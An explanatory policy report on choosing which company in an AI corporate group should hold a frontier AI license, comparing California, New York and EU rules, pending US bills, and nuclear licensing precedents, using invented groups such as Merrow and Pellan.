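# Deciding which company in an AI group should hold a frontier AI license

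## Why it matters which company holds the license

A frontier AI license would be a government's permission to develop or deploy the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments already license banks, airlines and nuclear reactors. Since 2023, politicians and AI executives in the United States have proposed something similar for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models above a legal threshold (more than 10²⁶ computing operations in California and New York). Under any such scheme, the regulator would have to name a license holder, the legal entity that is allowed to develop or deploy the models and is responsible for meeting the license conditions.

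The choice of license holder would be easy if one company did everything, but few leading AI developers are organized that way. One entity may appoint the directors while another employs the researchers and trains the models. The model weights (the learned numbers that allow whoever holds them to run the model) may be stored in someone else's data center, and the money may come from an investor with contractual rights to the technology. By itself, a license binds only the legal person it names. A regulator can therefore impose sensible conditions on a company that has no power to meet them.

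Press reports have already differed over which company in a group made a safety commitment, though the difference had little practical effect. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary AI safety accord in September 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* counted xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, among the signers. In December, when the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) listed SpaceX and not xAI. Both accounts may be loosely right, because xAI belongs to SpaceX. But a board that oversees only an AI laboratory will review different things from one that also oversees rockets and satellites.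 If lawmakers made the promise of board oversight binding, they would have to specify which board it applied to.

### Companies, parents and shares

An invented group called Merrow illustrates most of the vocabulary, which comes from company law. Merrow Labs employs 900 researchers and trains the models, so it is the operating developer. Merrow Cloud owns the data centers, and Merrow Pay runs a payments business. Merrow Holdings owns all three and employs 40 people, mostly lawyers and accountants.

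Each of the four companies has legal personality, which means the law treats it as a separate person that can own property, sign contracts, be sued and hold a license. Its shareholders have limited liability, so they ordinarily lose no more than they paid for their shares. If Merrow Labs cannot pay a fine, the regulator generally cannot collect it from Merrow Holdings instead. Courts can set this protection aside when owners have used a company as a sham, but they rarely do, so a regulator would be unwise to count on it.

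Merrow Holdings is the parent of three subsidiaries, which means it controls them. Control is the legal power to direct a company through votes, the choice of directors or other influence. Each law defines control differently, and a parent need not own most of a subsidiary's shares. Two entities are affiliates if one controls the other or the same entity controls both. All four Merrow companies are therefore affiliates of one another, and together they form a corporate group.

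The size of a shareholder's stake in a company is weak evidence of who controls it. A share usually gives its owner a claim on profits and a vote on who sits on the board, but a company can sell non-voting shares, which carry the claim without the vote. Some companies also give their founders shares with ten or more votes each. An investor can therefore own 40% of a company's value and have no say over its directors, while a founder with 5% picks them all.

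Leading AI developers also use two other forms. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the for-profit arm of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are both PBCs. A nonprofit parent has no shareholders and may not pay out profits to owners, but it can control a for-profit company if it has the right to appoint the board. PBC status legally allows directors to spend on safety at shareholders' expense, but how much they do so depends a good deal on who can replace them.

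### What a license adds to a duty to report

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how California, New York and Illinois have built their frontier AI laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer with a reporting duty may act as long as it gives the government the required information on time, whereas a developer that needs a license must get approval first. The regulator can attach conditions to the license, such as a security standard for the model weights or a duty to stop training when a model fails a test, and can revoke the license if the holder breaks them.

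Some proposals would give a government a license's power of withdrawal without its entry requirements. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) proposes that developers register their most advanced models with a national registry. They would disclose, in confidence, the computing power and data behind a model, its number of parameters, the tests they ran and the risks they know of, but they would not have to meet any standard. Commercial buyers would face penalties if they failed to check that a model's registration was valid, and customers would have to stop using the model if the government suspended its registration.

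A government can also halt a dangerous model without requiring developers to hold a license. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, combines binding federal standards with government examiners. To halt a dangerous model, a senior official would issue an emergency order. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold it. The government therefore has to justify stopping a model, whereas under a license the developer has to justify releasing it, and the model stays unreleased while the argument continues. Who has to make the case is probably the largest practical difference between the two designs.

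Addressing the wrong company is also a more serious mistake under licensing than under a reporting duty. If the wrong Merrow company files an incident report, the regulator still learns about the incident. But a license holder cannot secure weights it doesn't have or stop a training run it has no authority over, even if the license requires it to. Threatening to withdraw the license also works only if the holder would lose something as a result.

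### Proposals and practice in late 2026

As of December 2026, no government appears to issue a license specifically for developing frontier AI. Hadfield finds no AI-specific registration or licensing regime in the United States, and notes that China registers algorithms and chatbots. Registering those products is different from authorizing a company to train models. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models but does not require them to get a license first.

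The United States has moved toward prior approval without passing a law on it. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers can give national security agencies early access to their models. The arrangement is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block launches, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Yet in the same month the administration effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the result a "de facto" licensing scheme.

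In June, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic requiring export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), a brief trade-press account. If that is right, this is the closest existing thing to a frontier AI license that names a company. But an export license governs who abroad may have a model, not who may train one.

By July the administration was choosing which companies could use new models, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for releases. Outsiders cannot easily check which account is right, because the White House finalized its testing framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.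 In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the range of models the framework covers as unknown. Without the text, outsiders also cannot tell which company in a group has to comply.

Three bills in Congress would put the blocking power on a legal footing. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain, but they differ on what happens before a release:

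- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the one true licensing bill. A developer would need approval before it could release an advanced model. Schiff announced it on December 3, in a press release that Targeted News Service carried.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, hold models to federal safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.
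- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organizations, as MONITOR does, and sets no binding federal safety standards.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control of the industry's overall pace. The government could use a defined administrative process to block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases. The outline mentions licenses only for testers. Government agencies would test models themselves or license outside organizations to do it, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). An earlier Anthropic draft would have let the government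 block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*.

None of this is certain to become law. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto whatever they passed.

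The idea of licensing the developer itself is older. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI work above some level of capability. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework with a licensing body later that year. Some scholars still argue for regulating companies instead of models, but the two approaches differ less than they seem to on who holds the license. Even under MONITOR, some company has to file the application, accept the conditions and take the blame, and that company is the license holder whatever the statute calls it.

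A licensing rule that overlooks corporate groups can miss a developer it should cover. ARI's blueprint would cover a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. If Merrow Labs does the training and Merrow Holdings pays for it directly, then on a literal reading neither company meets both tests. The blueprint is an outline and not a bill, and one sentence adding up spending across affiliates would fix this.

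### Too low and too high

Suppose Congress passes a licensing law, and the regulator licenses Merrow Labs on condition that it keep a safety staff of sixty and stop training any model that fails a test for help with biological weapons. In March a model fails, and the chief executive of Labs stops the training. Merrow Holdings has promised its shareholders a launch in June, so that afternoon it votes its shares in Labs to replace the directors, and the new board restarts the training. Holdings could also act less visibly by cutting Labs' budget for the next year, which reduces the safety staff from sixty to fifteen.

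Labs has broken its conditions either way. The regulator can fine it, but Labs has only the money that Holdings provides. Withdrawing the license would hurt the group more, since it would lose its AI business, at least for a time. How long depends on how easily Holdings can move the researchers and the weights into a new subsidiary and apply again. The problem is worse if the license holder is lower in the group. If Merrow had put forward a small sales company as the applicant, the license holder would not even have had the power to stop the run in March.

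If Merrow Holdings holds the license, the conditions bind the company that can overrule every other company in the group, which is an advantage. But Holdings does not train models. Its lawyers and accountants cannot judge whether a safety test was sound, so the officer who signs the report relies on a summary from Labs, which is not a party to the license. Unless the statute goes further, an inspector who wants the training logs has authority over Holdings but not over Labs. If the license holder also needs approval for new directors or large acquisitions, Holdings must ask an AI regulator for permission to buy a rival payments company, and staff hired to understand model training will spend their time reviewing card fees.

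To avoid both errors, a regulator has to make its decisions in order. It first identifies which companies in the group train the models, employ the staff, hold the weights, pay for the work and can halt it. It uses those findings to choose the license holder. It then checks who controls the holder, which may be someone with few or no shares. Next it decides what the parents must promise, much as US banking law places obligations on companies that control banks, and what it needs from the cloud partners and investors with rights to the models. Last, it plans for change, because a group can sell its laboratory or move the weights to another company the year after the regulator issues the license.

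## Whom today's AI laws name as the developer

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have had to decide which company owes the duties in their AI laws, though not which company should hold a license. California and New York assign the duties to the company that trained the model, while the EU assigns them to the company that places the model on the European market. Often one company does both, but in a group like Merrow these can be different companies. None of these laws imposes safety duties on a parent company merely because it is the parent.

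### California: the person that trained the model

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model." The threshold for a general-purpose model to count as a frontier model is 10²⁶ training operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A lawyer applying the developer definition to Merrow has to ask which company did the training.

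Merrow Labs is the frontier developer because it employs the researchers and ran the training. Merrow Cloud supplied the machines, which does not count as training. The law firm DWT writes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* that New York's nearly identical definition excludes companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models. Merrow Holdings paid for the work, which does not count as training either, although a court might disagree if managers at Holdings had ordered the run and set its terms.

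Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and review it every year. Every three months, it must normally send the state a summary of any risk assessments it has made of its internal use of its models. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

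Suppose a lab earns $50 million a year, a tenth of SB 53's revenue threshold for large frontier developers. On its own, it has only the lighter duties. If a company with $10 billion in revenue controls it, their combined revenue is $10.05 billion and the lab is a large frontier developer. The parent still has no safety or reporting duties, because SB 53 places them only on frontier developers, not on their affiliates.

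The statute's stated aim is for the "large" category to cover well-resourced developers. This lab is well resourced only because of its parent, so it is a little odd that the parent does not have to give it any resources. The lab must write a framework and comply with it on whatever budget the parent allows.

The wording has other consequences for a group. If an intruder steals model weights from Merrow Cloud and someone is hurt as a result, Cloud has no duty under SB 53 to tell the state, or even Labs. The 15-day reporting period starts when Labs finds out. Labs can require Cloud by contract to report such thefts to it, but SB 53 does not make Labs do so. The ban on false statements also covers the frontier developer, so if the chief executive of Holdings falsely assures investors that the group's models pose no serious risk, the ban probably does not apply unless the executive was speaking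 for Labs.

SB 53 also leaves a gap because it adds up revenue across affiliates but not computing power. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose Labs trains a base model with 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations, and a new sister company, Merrow Tuning, adds 0.5 × 10²⁶ operations of reinforcement learning. The finished model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so it is a frontier model, but on a literal reading it has no frontier developer because neither company passed the threshold itself. A court could avoid this result by crediting Tuning with the computing power used to train the base model, and probably would if the split looked deliberate.

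New York's wording leaves less room for the argument than SB 53, whose own list of definitions does not include "person." The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines "person" to include a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert." This would make Labs and Tuning a frontier developer together, but it does not settle which of them has to file the paperwork.

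### Control without a number

Both states define affiliates by direct or indirect control, but neither defines "control" or sets a percentage threshold for it. This hardly matters for a wholly owned subsidiary, which its parent clearly controls.

The meaning of "control" matters a good deal for a lab with $50 million in revenue whose largest investor has $10 billion. Suppose the investor holds 30% of the votes, picks two of the seven directors and can veto the annual budget. If control requires a majority of votes, the investor is not an affiliate and the lab needs no framework. If a budget veto is enough, the lab is a large frontier developer. Some other laws set numerical tests for control, but here the lab makes the initial judgment, and it has an obvious reason to read "control" narrowly.

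This uncertainty doesn't affect the biggest developers, whose own revenues are far above $500 million, but it does affect young labs with few sales and a rich backer. New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would cover such labs based on their spending rather than revenue, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

New York's regulator could supply the missing test for control by regulation, but California would need a court ruling or a new statute. DWT notes that the regulator has broad power to make rules under New York's act, while the California agency in charge of SB 53 does not have such power under its own. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that a regulation can clarify a statutory definition but generally cannot override it.

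By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." It must consider how easily a company can tell whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can check. Leaving "control" undefined makes both harder. "Affiliate" is not among the three terms for review, but the department could reasonably raise it, since the definition of a large frontier developer depends on it.

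### New York: a filing that resembles a license

Of these laws, New York's RAISE Act comes closest to licensing a company. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act's definitions of frontier developer, large frontier developer and affiliate match those in California's SB 53, but its Section 1428 has no counterpart there. Under that section, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement, and must pay a share of the regulator's costs.

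The regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10. Large developers have until January 1 to register. DIGIT had just made its first full-time hire when WRFA-LP's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) appeared in September, though the office could also draw on the department's existing staff.

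Registration resembles licensing in that a particular company has to file before it acts, helps pay for its own supervision, and is named on a public list. But Section 1428 sets no safety standard for the applicant, and it gives DIGIT no ground to refuse a complete and truthful statement or to revoke a registration because a model turns out to be dangerous.

The statement lists the developer's names and addresses, certain owners, and three contacts for government inquiries. The statute does not require it to identify the directors, the company that stores the weights, or the person who can stop a training run, all of which a licensing authority would want to know.

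A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes hands or the reported information changes materially. Four events at Merrow show how these triggers would work:

- Labs transfers its models to a sister company. Labs must renew, because the models have a new owner.
- Merrow Holdings, while still private, sells a fifth of its shares to a new investor. Labs probably has to renew, because the investor now indirectly owns 20% of it and belongs on its ownership list.
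- Labs gives a partner an exclusive right to use a model but keeps the title to it. The ownership trigger does not apply.
- Holdings replaces every director of Labs in one afternoon. Labs need not renew, because the statute does not require the statement to name directors.

The last of these is the most worrying for safety. It is how Holdings restarted a halted training run in the earlier example.

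The penalties are small for companies of this size. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information, plus any unpaid assessments. A full year at that rate comes to $365,000, or about 0.07% of $500 million. If a large developer fails to transmit a required document, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* interprets this as covering the disclosure statement too. The act provides for financial penalties but not for an order to stop using the model. StateScoop reports that RAISE Act 2.0 would let the attorney general ask a court to halt dangerous activities.

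The penalty clause could also cause trouble. The ban in section 1428 applies to a "large frontier developer," but the penalty applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model," a term the act never defines. DIGIT probably could not fine Merrow Cloud for running the model on its servers, because the daily penalty is for failing to file "as required by this section," and only the large frontier developer has to file.

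Another clause preserves a developer's right to argue that another person was responsible for a harm. Labs could defend itself by blaming Holdings for cutting the safety budget. That might well be true, but the state could not seek a penalty from Holdings for the cut under the RAISE Act, because Holdings is not a frontier developer.

### What the ownership list loses when a developer goes public

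If the developer or its ultimate parent is a private company, the disclosure statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer or did so at any time in the previous five years. A beneficial owner is whoever gets the benefits of ownership, even if the shares are in another name. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50% or more.

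Tarn, an invented lab with no parent, goes public by issuing new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company. None of the existing owners sells any shares, and each of their stakes shrinks by a tenth.

| Owner | Stake before | Stake after | Listed before | Listed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 27% | 24.3% | Yes | No |
| Founder | 18% | 16.2% | Yes | No |
| Venture fund | 12% | 10.8% | Yes | No |
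| Foreign state fund | 6% | 5.4% | Yes | No |
| Staff and small holders, each under 5% | 37% | 33.3% | No | No |
| New public shareholders, each under 5% | 0% | 10% | No | No |
| Former investor that sold its 8% two years ago | 0% | 0% | Yes | No |

Tarn's list goes from five names to none, although the stakes of its four big owners have barely changed. A list with a 50% threshold can have at most two names, and will usually have one or none.

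Federal securities law partly makes up for the loss. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares generally has to disclose the stake publicly, so DIGIT could look up most of the current owners. It would not find the former investor in those disclosures, and it might not find a large holder of non-voting shares.

The effect on renewals is probably worse. While Tarn is private, an investor that goes from 3% to 30% adds a name to the list, and Tarn probably has to file again. After the offering the same purchase changes nothing in the statement, so DIGIT hears nothing from Tarn until the next regular renewal. (Even a private Tarn might not have to report an investor's move from 10% to 30%, because the statute asks who the owners are and not how much each one holds.)

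Even the 5% list covers only owners, so it would omit a trust that appoints most of the board but owns no shares. The statute also does not specify whether a 5% "interest" means votes or economic value, which a company with several share classes, such as Anthropic, would have to settle before filing.

Both rules apply to a private lab with a publicly traded parent, because each depends on the status of the developer "or" its ultimate parent, and the section does not specify which rule prevails. A cautious lawyer would file the longer list. DIGIT can probably resolve this in its form, since section 1428 requires the statement to contain whatever information the office asks for. It could use the same power to ask about directors and appointment rights. Demanding a 5% list from a plainly public company would be riskier, because the legislature chose a 50% threshold for public companies.

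### The European Union: the company that markets the model

The EU AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. A provider is a company that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The law firm CMS points out in *General-purpose AI models* that the model's provider may be a different company from the provider of an AI system that contains the model.

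If Merrow Holdings commissions a model from Labs and sells it under the Holdings name, Holdings is the provider, even though Labs did all the technical work. Under California law, Labs would still be the developer. A small European sales company could also become the provider if it had Labs train a model and marketed it as its own. It would have documentation and safety duties that it could meet only with Labs' help. If it resold the model under Labs' name, Labs would remain the provider.

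The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address harder cases. They explain how the Commission interprets the act's key terms, according to *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* from Sorbonne University's AI center (SCAI), but they do not bind the courts. According to LexBlog, when a consortium has a model developed, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator but may be the consortium itself. Naming the coordinator seems more useful when the consortium is only a contract among its members, since a contract has no staff and cannot pay a fine.

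A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider in the EU if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a company that adds 2 × 10²⁵ becomes a provider. It would not be a frontier developer in California, because even the total of 5 × 10²⁵ is below the threshold there. The modifier's EU duties normally cover only the modification, but if the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, which the act presumes above 10²⁵ operations, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission.

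Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the one-third figure is an indicator and applies only to downstream actors. The original developer can retrain its model to any extent without creating a new one. In a corporate group, it is hard to decide when a sister company counts as downstream. A sister company that fine-tunes the model on the provider's behalf probably does not, but one that takes the model and sells its own version looks much more like an outside modifier.

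The size of the group may matter most for fines. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose the small lab has €50 million in turnover and its parent has €10 billion. If only the lab's turnover counts, 3% is €1.5 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million. If the combined turnover counts, the maximum is €301.5 million.

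The EU's AI Act does not settle whether the maximum fine depends on the provider's own turnover or its group's. The article on model providers refers to "their" turnover. The act's general article on penalties uses the word "undertaking," which in EU competition law means the whole economic unit, including a parent that exercises decisive influence. The EU's Court of Justice has applied that meaning to the ceilings on data-protection fines. The Commission would have a decent case for the same approach here, but a small provider could reasonably object that the wording is different. Even if the Commission won, using group turnover would raise the maximum fine without making the parent a provider, much as group revenue in California increases a lab's duties without giving the parent any.

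| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duties | The person that trained, or began training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | The same, but "person" includes joint ventures and groups acting in concert | The company that develops a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market |
| What affiliates count toward | The $500 million revenue test | The $500 million revenue test | Possibly the turnover that caps a fine |
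| What the developer discloses about its owners | Nothing | If private, current holders of 5% or more and those of the past five years; if publicly traded, only holders of 50% or more | Nothing |

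## Choosing the license holder within a group

Each of today's AI laws identifies the developer by a single activity. A license would set conditions on several activities, such as storing the weights safely and halting a release, and different companies in a group may be in charge of them. The regulator therefore has to find out which company is in charge of each activity before it chooses the license holder.

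### Six functions to trace

The six functions that matter most are deciding to train a model, employing the researchers, holding the weights, running the computers, deploying the model, and making the final decision on whether to halt a training run or a release.

Pellan, an invented group, shows how these functions can be spread across companies. The parent, Pellan Group, owns four subsidiaries. Pellan Research has 600 employees, who design and train the models. Pellan IP has two employees and owns the group's intellectual property, including the legal rights to the weights. Pellan Compute runs the data centers. Pellan Ireland sells access to the models outside the United States from an office in Dublin. The other four companies and the regulator are American.

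| Function | Evidence to ask for | Who performs it at Pellan |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to train | Approvals and budget for the last large run | Research proposes a run; the parent's investment committee approves anything above $50 million |
| Employing the researchers | Payroll, and who can dismiss or reassign people | Research |
| Holding the weights | A list of every copy and of everyone with the decryption keys | IP has the title; Compute stores the main copies; Research has the keys to them; Ireland has its own copy and its own keys |
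| Running the computers | Data-center contracts and administrator accounts | Compute, plus a few servers at Ireland |
| Deploying | Customer contracts, and the accounts that can switch access on | Research for American customers, Ireland for everyone else |
| Last word on halting | Who may order a halt and who may reverse it | Research's chief executive can order one; the parent's board can reverse it |

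Pellan IP owns the model, but its two employees have never seen a safety test, so asking who owns the model would not help a regulator choose the license holder. The group has separated the legal title to the weights, the stored copies and the keys that decrypt them. The keys matter most from day to day, since an encrypted copy is useless without them. But the title still matters, because Pellan IP could, without asking Research, sell an outsider the right to use the weights.

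The power to reverse a halt matters more for safety than the power to order one. Formal powers can also differ from practice, so the regulator should ask for the records of the last run that went badly and check whom the engineers called first.

### Five possible answers

The regulator can then ask four questions about each possible arrangement. Can the license holder carry out the conditions? Can the regulator take the holder to court? Does the holder have enough staff and money? Would losing the license stop the risky activity? The last answer depends partly on the statute, which has to forbid anyone to train or deploy a frontier model without a license. Otherwise a company that lost its license could pass the work to an unlicensed sister company.

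For Pellan as it stands, the answers are roughly these:

| License holder | Can it carry out the conditions? | Can the regulator reach it in court? | Does it have the staff and money? | Would losing the license stop the activity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research alone | Until the parent overrules it | Yes | Staff, but only the money the parent provides | At Research, though a sister company could apply to take over |
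| The parent alone | Only by instructing its subsidiaries | Yes | Money, but few technical staff | Across the group |
| All five, each with its own license | Each can do its own part | Yes, if Ireland accepts US jurisdiction | Not at Pellan IP | Only if the regulator revokes the right ones |
| All five on one license with stated roles | Yes, if the roles match the facts | Yes, if Ireland accepts US jurisdiction | Yes, taken together | Across the group |
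| Research, with undertakings from the parent | Yes, while the parent keeps its promises | Yes | Yes, if the parent promises funding | Across the group, if the parent promises that too |

The best argument for licensing Research alone is that the company that runs the safety tests would also answer for them. Inspectors would have one place to go, and there would be little doubt about whom to prosecute. Research is already the frontier developer under California's definition, so it would not need a second compliance department. But the parent could overrule Research or cut its budget, as Merrow Labs's parent could. Pellan Ireland, with its own copy and keys, could also keep serving a model that Research had withdrawn.

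Licensing the parent alone deals with both problems, since Pellan Group can give orders to every other company. The parent also can't escape a revocation by moving the researchers to a new subsidiary, because the new company would depend on the license that the parent had lost. But the parent lacks competence in safety, as Merrow Holdings did. Even if it hired safety experts, its lawyers might well advise it not to use them much, since a parent that directs a subsidiary's daily work is more exposed to lawsuits over that work.

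Separate licenses for all five companies would cover every function. The regulator could inspect Compute's logs or fine Ireland directly, without relying on contracts between sister companies. But no company would be responsible for the overall result. Suppose Research withdraws a model on Monday and emails Ireland, but the message goes to someone on leave, and European customers keep using the model until Thursday. Each company could fairly argue that it complied with its own license, since Research withdrew the model and Ireland followed every instruction it read. Pellan IP would also have to hire experts just to qualify for a license, and outside cloud companies would probably need licenses too.

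A single license that states each company's role keeps them all directly answerable to the regulator and puts their duties in one document. If no company's role covers the group's servers in Dublin, for example, someone is likely to notice before the regulator issues the license. The main weakness is that staff move and companies share managers, so after a year or two the stated roles may no longer match who gives the orders.

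The regulator could also license Research and require undertakings from Pellan Group. One competent company would then be responsible for safety, and the parent would give up the powers it could use to interfere. Promises made only to Research would be nearly worthless, because the parent picks the directors who could waive them. Even promises made to the regulator may be slow to enforce. A court can order the parent to pay overdue safety funding months later, but a model released over Research's objection may cause harm within a day. The license should therefore lapse automatically if the parent overrides a halt by Research.

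### One operator and four owners at Vogtle

American nuclear regulators have for decades issued licenses that state each company's role, because utilities often share the cost of a reactor. Unit 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia has four owners. According to the market-intelligence firm IIR, Georgia Power owns 45.7%, Oglethorpe Power 30%, the Municipal Electric Authority of Georgia 22.7% and the city of Dalton 1.6%. A fifth company, Southern Nuclear, operates the reactor but owns none of it.

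The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Combined License Vogtle Electric Generating Plant Unit 3*, issued in 2012, names five licensees, Southern Nuclear and the reactor's four owners. It authorizes Southern Nuclear to construct, possess, use and operate the reactor, and the owners to "possess but not operate" it. All five must obey the Atomic Energy Act and the commission's rules, but the detailed conditions bind Southern Nuclear. It must complete the start-up tests in order, stay below the power limit, and report any breach of those requirements within 24 hours.

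The commission found that Southern Nuclear was technically qualified, and that Southern Nuclear and the owners together were financially qualified. An AI regulator could likewise let different companies supply the staff and the money.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Renewed Facility Operating License* for Unit 2 divides the duties further. Southern Nuclear must carry out the physical and cyber security plans, while the owners must maintain financial protection against public liability claims. Georgia Power must meet conditions meant to protect competition in the electricity market. In those conditions, "Power Company" also covers Georgia Power's successors and, with some exceptions, any affiliate that owns generation or transmission facilities in the state. The same drafting would suit an AI license, where a ban on selling the weights could bind whichever Pellan company held them next.

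Southern Nuclear came out of a reorganization within one corporate group, so Vogtle is a closer precedent for Pellan than a venture among unrelated companies would be. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order Approving Southern Nuclear Operating Company, Inc., as Exclusive Operator* (1997), Southern Nuclear and Georgia Power both belong to The Southern Company. The group formed Southern Nuclear in December 1990 to bring its nuclear staff into one organization. A group with AI researchers in several subsidiaries could create its license holder the same way.

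The reorganization also led to a dispute about who was in charge. Allen Mosbaugh and Marvin Hobby, two former Georgia Power employees, alleged that the company had illegally transferred its operating licenses to Southern Nuclear, according to a notice from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997). A hearing board narrowed that issue to whether Georgia Power had misled the regulator about who controlled operations at Vogtle, according to a filing with the commission. The case was settled before the board reached a decision, so it never established whether the allegation was true. Even so, a license can name one operator while people inside the company believe that another is giving the orders.

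A license with several holders must also specify who pays if one of them cannot. Suppose a repair at Unit 3 costs $100 million and Oglethorpe, which has a 30% share, goes bankrupt. If each owner pays only its own share, $30 million of the cost goes unpaid. Under joint and several liability, the regulator could demand that $30 million from another owner.

Travers (2000), in *Denial of Petition on Joint and Several Liability (PRM-50-64)*, explains that the commission normally lets each owner pay only its own share. It reserves the right to consider joint liability in "highly unusual situations" where an owner has defaulted and public safety is at stake, and then only for owners with more than trivial shares. Six utilities had asked it to give up that option and to seek payment from the operator first. Travers, the commission's top staff official, recommended refusing, partly because precedent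 did not support such a sharp distinction between operators and other owners. An AI license that gave Pellan IP a small role would need a similar rule, or the company's lawyers would argue that its small role limits what it owes.

The Vogtle licenses do not solve the problem of an interfering parent company. The Southern Company owns both the operator and the largest owner of the plant, but it is not a licensee. The commission must consent to any transfer of rights under the license, but that requirement does not cover a parent telling its subsidiary's managers what to do.

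### Why British licensees must control the site

In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) requires an applicant that belongs to a larger group to show that it will be the "controlling mind" of the site. The parent may provide funding and influence strategy, but the applicant needs independent authority over the site and responsibility for it.

The license holder has absolute responsibility for meeting the license conditions, and it must pay for injuries and property damage even when it is not at fault. An earlier edition of the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licensing nuclear installations* therefore says it must be clear which body is legally responsible. That body should have effective day-to-day control over everything on the site, including the work of contractors and tenants, because it would be unfair and of little use to make a company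 pay for accidents it had no power to prevent.

The earlier edition also gives examples of how a parent should behave. The licensee must be able to shut down the plant without asking its parent. The parent's control of funding should not leave the licensee short of the money it needs for safety, and the parent's representatives should not dominate the licensee's board. The parent also should not be able to take away technical staff unless the two companies have agreed on a substitute.

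Pellan Research would pass the shutdown test on a literal reading, since its chief executive can order a halt without asking anyone. But the parent could reverse the order an hour later, so an AI license would also have to rule out reversals.

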